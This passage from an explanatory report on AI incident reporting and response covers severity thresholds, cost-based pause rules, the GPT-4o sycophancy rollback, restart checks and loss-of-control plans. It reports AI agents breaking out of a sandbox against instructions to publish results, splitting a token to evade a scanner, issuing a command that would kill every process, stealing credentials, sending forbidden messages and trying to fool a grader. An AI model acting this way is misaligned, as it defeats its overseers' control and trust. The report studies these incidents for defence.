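New York first planned to require reporting only at much higher levels of harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but then adopted California's definition. Under that definition, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt and, as far as anyone has reported, the agent did not deceive OpenAI. The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because agents tried to fool a grader they believed was checking their work. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether this materially increased catastrophic risk.

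Some definitions are also hard to apply quickly. The AI Act's definition, for example, includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Before engineers could monitor for these, someone would have to list the obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in a company's data.

### The proposal for a 24-hour notification

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US law on AI incidents. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Under the law, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that a frontier model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat, before releasing the model. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm.

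For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone with technical skills but no security training find and exploit weaknesses in realistic systems. If such a person did this with the model's help, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of finding out, even if the person had caused no damage. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega models these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

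The proposal usefully requires the developer to say in advance what would count as bad news. But Ortega sets no minimum for how much an event must weaken a claim. One user who gets past a filter weakens the claim that the filter works, and a popular model might produce hundreds of such events a day. A developer could also avoid reporting by writing vague claims that no event could contradict. An agency could reduce both problems by approving the claims before release and agreeing on how much contrary evidence requires a report.

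The proposal covers only publicly available models, so it would not have applied to the research model behind most of the July attack. Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for models they use internally. When he wrote the proposal, he thought existing systems probably didn't threaten national security. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra critical for hacking, so the proposal now looks less premature.

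### Weak signals and false alarms

Supporters of low reporting thresholds argue that the best chance to act often comes before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging forbidden messages. A rule that required reports only after injuries would not have required them to tell anyone. Aviation, finance and other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses for this reason, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

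The argument for high thresholds is that each report takes someone's time. Sidhu and colleagues write that developers' automated monitors already produce so many alerts that checking them is a considerable burden, and the burden will probably grow. Raising the monitors' thresholds would save work, but the monitors already miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

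Suppose that companies see 10,000 odd events a year, and 20 of them are early signs of something serious. With invented figures, a low and a high threshold might compare like this:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 2,000 | 50 |
| Early signs included | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Share of reports that are early signs | About 1 in 111 | About 1 in 8 |
| Work at four hours per report | 8,000 hours | 200 hours |

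About five full-time staff could handle 8,000 hours of work, which a national government can easily afford. Keeping them attentive is harder, because people who find nothing in a hundred reports tend to read the next one less carefully. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue.

Two severity thresholds would work better than one. Companies could send a short standard notice for any event above the low threshold, and software could search the notices for patterns, so nobody would have to answer each one. For the few events above the high threshold, companies would phone someone with the authority to act. Companies would send as few notices as possible if the notices were long or if authorities punished companies for sending them.

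In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines that sort security incidents in generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines divide the work into four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and recovering. They also recommend automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

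Having several severity levels lets an authority respond to a small incident without treating it as a national emergency. But Zhang and colleagues think that China's rules overall still focus mainly on harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want developers to test for catastrophic risks as well. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes closer to this, with "yellow lines" that give early warning about a model's abilities and "red lines" that can lead to limits on its development or release. Zhang and colleagues give no evidence of how well either system has worked in a real incident, so China's example supports using levels more than it supports any particular threshold.

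Leaving the decision to developers would probably produce too few warnings. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it. The developer bears the costs of a warning, while most of the benefits go to others. Suppose sharing a warning costs a developer $200,000 in staff time and lost business, but saves it $50,000 and saves each of ten other companies $100,000. The eleven companies together gain $850,000, but the developer loses $150,000, so it has a financial reason to say nothing. For the same reason, developers tend to spend too little on preparing to coordinate with others. Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that improvising entirely would probably be too slow in an AI crisis, and recommends using existing channels between technical experts and policymakers.

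### Whom the retailer should tell

None of the AI laws above is likely to require the retailer to report its wrong refunds. It should still contact anyone who can do something that it can't:

- The payment processor, at once, because it may be able to stop transfers that haven't gone through.
- The model provider, on the first day, because other customers may have the same fault.
- The police, if the ledger points to organised fraud.
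- Its customers, if it can't rule out that the agent exposed their bank details.
- The data-protection authority, if the law requires it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

The payment processor needs transaction numbers, and the provider needs the model version and request numbers. Both should also get the retailer's ratings of harm so far, potential harm and confidence, so that they can judge the urgency. If the problem is urgent, the retailer should phone, get the name of the person who takes it on, and try another contact if nobody has taken it on within an hour.

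## Acting before the assessment is complete

The retailer disabled its agent's payment login 35 minutes before writing its first report, when nobody knew why the agent was paying strangers. The decision was easy because the measure was narrow and anyone could reverse it in a minute. Broader measures are more disruptive, and responders often have to choose among them with just as little evidence.

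### Matching the measure to the hazard

| Measure | Hazard it addresses | Typical speed | Cost to users | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input or account | Deliberate misuse, or planted text that responders have identified | Minutes | Small, except for customers blocked by mistake | Destroys almost nothing |
| Revoke access | Excessive access, or a stolen credential | Minutes | Tasks that need the access stop | Little, if responders disable the account and don't delete it |
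| Disable a tool | Harm through one kind of action, such as refunds | Minutes to hours | Staff have to do the task by hand | Little, though unfinished work may be lost |
| Restrict a use | Bad answers on one subject or to one group | Hours | Those users lose the service | Little |
| Return to an earlier version | A faulty change to the model, prompt or harness | Minutes for a prompt, a day or so for a model with many users | Improvements disappear and old faults return | Overwrites the faulty version unless someone has copied it |
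| Suspend the model | Severe harm that nothing narrower will stop, or an unknown cause | Minutes for one service, longer for every copy | Everyone loses the service | Destroys the memory of running agents unless someone takes a snapshot |

The speeds are rough, and they assume that somebody on duty has the authority and the passwords.

Responders who know where the hazard lies can choose the narrowest measure that covers it. If they don't know, a narrow measure may target the wrong cause. Suppose a retailer's AI system is issuing improper refunds, and the retailer blocks a phrase that customers seem to be using to trick it. If the real cause is that the system misreads the returns policy, the refunds will continue. Disabling the refund tool stops them in either case, so it's better to base the first measure on how the harm reaches people than on its suspected cause.

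Even a narrow measure can fail without anyone noticing. Reco, a security vendor, considers revoking a credential the fastest and most precise way to stop an agent in most cases, but warns that open sessions may stay active. Engineers should therefore try the old credential themselves after revoking it. Disabling a whole integration affects everyone who uses it, and Reco thinks teams often make the mistake of suspending the underlying account first, when a narrower measure would be enough.

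Responders can also slow a system down without stopping it. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a toolkit from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that includes limiting how often people can query a model and restricting access to approved users. A cap of five refunds an hour would have kept the retailer's overnight total below 30 refunds, though it wouldn't have repaired the agent. Few of these tools work on open-weight models.

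Microsoft arranges its measures in three stages. In the first hour, responders block inputs they know to be harmful, switch on filters and restrict access. Over the first day, they extend the blocks to related variants, and in the following days or weeks they fix the source of the problem. Microsoft regards blocklists as temporary. A fraudster can reword a blocked phrase in seconds, so a retailer that still depends on its blocklist after a month has probably not fixed the source.

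### When a pause pays for itself

Suppose that pausing a service costs $20,000 an hour and that a real hazard would cause $500,000 of harm an hour. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, pausing pays when:

*p* × $500,000 > $20,000, so *p* > 20,000 ÷ 500,000, or 4%

A company that waits until the hazard seems more likely than not will wait much too long. When the probability of a hazard is 40%, each hour the company keeps the service running causes an average of $200,000 of harm and saves $20,000.

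By the same calculation, the retailer didn't need a diagnosis before acting. Its agent paid out $37,600 in about five and a half hours, or roughly $6,700 an hour. If handling refunds by hand costs $100 an hour, disabling the payment login saves money on average once the chance of more wrong refunds at that rate exceeds 1.5%.

The threshold changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Calculation | Pause if the probability exceeds |
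|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 20,000 ÷ 500,000 | 4% |
| The pause would prevent only half of the harm | 20,000 ÷ 250,000 | 8% |
| The company can later recover 60% of the loss | 20,000 ÷ 200,000 | 10% |
| The harm is irreversible, and the company values it at $5 million an hour | 20,000 ÷ 5,000,000 | 0.4% |
| The pause itself causes $180,000 of harm an hour | 200,000 ÷ 500,000 | 40% |

A team could spend a whole morning arguing over the dollar value of an irreversible harm, such as a leaked medical record. It can instead work out how large the harm would have to be to justify a pause. If the engineers put the probability at 1%, a pause is justified when the harm exceeds $2 million an hour, and people can often agree on whether it does without agreeing on an exact value. If the probability threshold for a pause is as low as 0.4%, almost any suspicion would shut the service down, so the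 company should look for a cheaper measure that prevents only the irreversible harm. For example, the retailer can cut its agent's access to stored bank details but let it keep answering questions about deliveries.

Money is also an awkward measure when a pause endangers people. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells patients whether they need to come in. With the chatbot off, patients wait for a nurse, and the hospital expects one dangerous delay every ten hours, or 0.1 an hour. A faulty chatbot would give one dangerous answer an hour. If a delay and a wrong answer are equally serious, the hospital should switch the chatbot off when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1 ÷ 1, or 10%. Calling in extra nurses to halve the delays would lower the threshold to 5%, so arranging a substitute in advance makes it easier to act early.

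The rule works poorly if a company counts only its own losses. If customers would bear $450,000 of the $500,000, the company's threshold rises to $20,000 ÷ $50,000, or 40%. It would keep the service running at a probability of 30%, costing its customers an average of $135,000 an hour.

All of these probabilities are guesses, but a team doesn't need an exact figure if its members' estimates run from 10% to 50% and the threshold is 4%. It also helps if the company has estimated the other inputs before an incident. These include the losses from a pause and the losses from doing nothing, the second of which is part of the decision tree that Saul recommends.

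### When to wait for a test

Suppose the probability is 10% and the engineers could settle the question with a two-hour test. Leaving the service on during the test would cause 2 × 0.10 × $500,000, or $100,000, of harm on average, while a two-hour pause costs $40,000, so the company should pause the service while it tests. At a probability of 2%, the expected harm falls to $20,000, and the company should leave the service on during the test.

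This assumes that the company can end the pause as soon as the result arrives. If a large service takes a day to restart, any pause costs at least 24 × $20,000, or $480,000. Waiting for a fully reliable test, and pausing only if it finds the hazard, would cost:

0.10 × ($1,000,000 + $480,000) = $148,000 on average

Waiting is now much cheaper than pausing at once, and stays cheaper until the probability reaches about 32%. The company still shouldn't wait if two hours of harm could kill someone.

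A test is a reason to wait only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the probability of a hazard is 10%, and a test detects a real hazard half the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3%, which is still above the basic threshold of 4%, so the company would stay paused whatever the result. If the test instead detected a real hazard 80% of the time, a clean result would lower the probability to 2.2%, and the company could resume.

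### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI made this kind of decision when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o from a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

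Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. It now calls that decision "the wrong call". None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

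The testers' impressions were weak evidence, but delaying an update is one of the least disruptive kinds of pause, because the earlier version keeps working and users lose only a few days of improvements. A small probability of a serious fault was therefore enough to justify more testing. OpenAI has since accepted much of this argument and committed to blocking launches because of qualitative warnings, even when user tests look good.

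OpenAI sensibly began with the faster fix, a new system prompt that took effect within hours. The company says this reduced much of the harm but gives no measurements. The rollback was slower but didn't depend on a diagnosis, because restoring the old version removed every suspected change at once, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 2 May, days after the rollback, OpenAI was still trying to understand fully what had gone wrong.

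OpenAI might have acted sooner than Sunday. It didn't need to wait until the problem was clear, and it could have tried changing the system prompt on Saturday with almost no downside. But it's unclear from its accounts how strong the evidence was by then, or how many people the update harmed. OpenAI also admits that it didn't announce the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed the flattery would have had little reason to connect it with a new version.

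### The long-horizon model

In 2026 OpenAI paused a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Only OpenAI staff could use the model, and a few of them were trying it under supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

In one case, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Nothing dangerous had leaked, but OpenAI could not take the method back, and the same would have been true of a leaked password.

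In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model openly wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these, without fully knowing how often the model would do such things. It then built tests from the recorded failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity.

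One of the missed actions shows how much a rating can depend on that judgement. The model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. This may well have been harmless if nothing else was running on the machine, but a rating based on potential harm would have been higher if the machine was shared.

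OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July, it reported seeing no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since. That same day, it found the Hugging Face credentials that its test agents had stolen.

The attack came from tests with the hacking safeguards switched off, not from the supervised use that OpenAI had repaired, so it doesn't show that the company was wrong to restore access. But it does suggest that OpenAI addressed the problem too narrowly. A model that will spend an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox is a hazard wherever it runs, and OpenAI's later replay of the attack suggests that better monitoring could have caught it in time. In June, the company could have asked which other runs used similarly persistent models without the new monitor.

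### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's next pause was much broader. OpenAI said in August that immediately after the attack it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume.

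OpenAI also stopped some training, including part of the training for its next model, Astra, for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the attack. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns.

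By 18 August, OpenAI was continuing smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment first. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

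OpenAI made most of these decisions before anyone understood the attack. Its own report and the outside investigators' report came out only two days before the large run restarted. Given that uncertainty, it was reasonable to hold back the biggest run longest, since a small run would probably do less damage if the safeguards failed and could reveal whether they worked.

OpenAI based the scope of its first pause, in July, on what agents could access. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered later, supports that choice because the agent responsible was doing ordinary research. If OpenAI had stopped only its hacking tests, agents with similar tasks could have kept working with the same access.

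Astra's supply-chain attacks in AISI's later simulation suggest that the pauses did less to change how the models behave. Two weeks of stronger isolation and monitoring can make such an attack harder to carry out from inside OpenAI, but customers who give the model internet access run it without OpenAI's sandbox.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted days before OpenAI's announcement that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. At the time it still blamed its incidents mainly on a misconfigured test, an explanation it revised in September. Its confidence in August therefore looks premature, although a pause in training wouldn't by itself have corrected the explanation. The correction came from rerunning and rereading the incidents.

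Both companies had financial reasons for their choices. OpenAI says its new standards caused great expense and delay, and experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A developer that pauses by itself also gives its competitors time to catch up. According to the first of the two Axios articles, Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

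### What to check before restarting

Responders also have to decide when a pause can end. The seventh of the practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers this decision for developers' training and testing. As National Law Review summarises it, a developer should:

1. Rebuild the system from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, container images and tool settings.
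2. Patch or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited.
3. Check that the monitors, logs, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and limits on permissions all work.
4. Confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

The Vanguard USA adds that activity should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Someone then has to sign a statement such as "we have not tested the agent with emails in other languages", which may prompt them to order the test.

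A retailer can follow the same order. It has no weights to verify, but it can pin the exact model version and reinstall the harness from a trusted copy. It should then test each safeguard by setting it off, for example by pressing the emergency stop and checking that the agent stops.

Patching alone is not enough before a restart. OpenAI made repairs before restarting ExploitGym in July, and a test that replayed the old route would probably have passed, but agents found another way to exchange messages within a day. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so a restart test should also let the agent look for new routes in an isolated environment.

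Randomness in a model's behavior can make a monitor look more effective in replays than it is. OpenAI cautions that its replays of the long-horizon model don't necessarily lead to the same misaligned actions. A replay in which the model doesn't misbehave doesn't test the monitor. Suppose an agent repeats its attack in three of ten replays, and the monitor catches all three. A monitor that caught only 37% of attacks would still catch all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the result can't rule out that the monitor misses more than 60% of attacks. Counting all ten replays as successes would hide this uncertainty.

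The engineers also designed the new controls knowing the details of this incident. A monitor that checks for the address the agent contacted or the names it gave its files will do very well in the replay, but perhaps badly against a different attack. To test for this, the engineers can hold back a second incident, or a variant written by a colleague, and run it once the controls are finished. A pass shows that the controls can stop the behaviour, but the model may be just as inclined to attempt it.

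An incident during training is harder for developers to handle because the model may learn from the repair. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, resuming training with the offending runs still marked as successes would reward the model for them, and penalising its written reasoning could teach it to hide the behaviour.

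Because the restart test is not conclusive, the restart should be gradual. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of repair, with criteria for ending it. The retailer could first have the agent propose refunds for a clerk to approve, then let it issue refunds below $20 by itself, and finally restore the higher limit. It should measure each period in cases rather than days. If the agent handles 75 refund requests a day, four days without a wrong refund would rule out an error rate above about 1%, while a long weekend with ten requests would show almost nothing. The retailer should also decide beforehand what would make it pause again, since a manager who has just announced that the problem is fixed may explain away the next odd refund.

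### When nobody can switch the system off

Every measure so far depends on someone still controlling the system. Other plans cover loss-of-control incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of these: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack doesn't meet this definition because OpenAI could still stop its agents.

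If the operator can't stop the system, responders have to act on what it needs to keep running, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The proposed measures depend on whether an AI system is deliberately working against people (adversarial) or people have lost control because of how systems interact (accidental), for example when many agents compete for resources faster than anyone can follow.

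| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems used as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Shutting down networks or splitting them up, denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national limits on networks and computing |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

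Accidental cases call for circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Against an adversarial system, officials would escalate step by step, because the system will adapt to each measure. Responders would also have to remove the threat before lifting containment. The system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines, so rebuilding from verified copies, which is enough for a retailer, wouldn't make it safe to reconnect everything else.

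The main objection to these measures is that most are untested. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. A country can't rehearse turning off its electricity, and doing so could kill people whether or not it stopped the AI system. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that losing power could affect life-support equipment.

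The decision rule is little help at this scale. If the possible harm is the end of humanity, almost any probability seems to justify a shutdown, including probabilities that nobody can distinguish from zero. An official who followed the rule literally would black out a country because of a rumour. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and argues that the response should work even when both are poor. Leaving them out may be tolerable for an automatic switch in one data centre that resets in minutes, but the decision to shut down a country's systems depends mostly on the quality of the evidence.

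Responders may also be unable to tell in time whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. In July, OpenAI's agents showed signs of both, with unplanned coordination and attempts to fool a grader, and it took weeks to establish this.

Supporters can reply that improvising would be worse, and that the easier parts of these plans are useful anyway. Gruetzemacher recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, so that a shutdown does less damage and officials are readier to order one. This reduces the harm from a pause in the decision rule, and it would also help in a storm or a cyberattack. Developers can test circuit-breakers now at the level of a single data centre. A drill can measure how many minutes it takes for every process to end after the order to stop, and show whether any agent is still running somewhere the order didn't reach.
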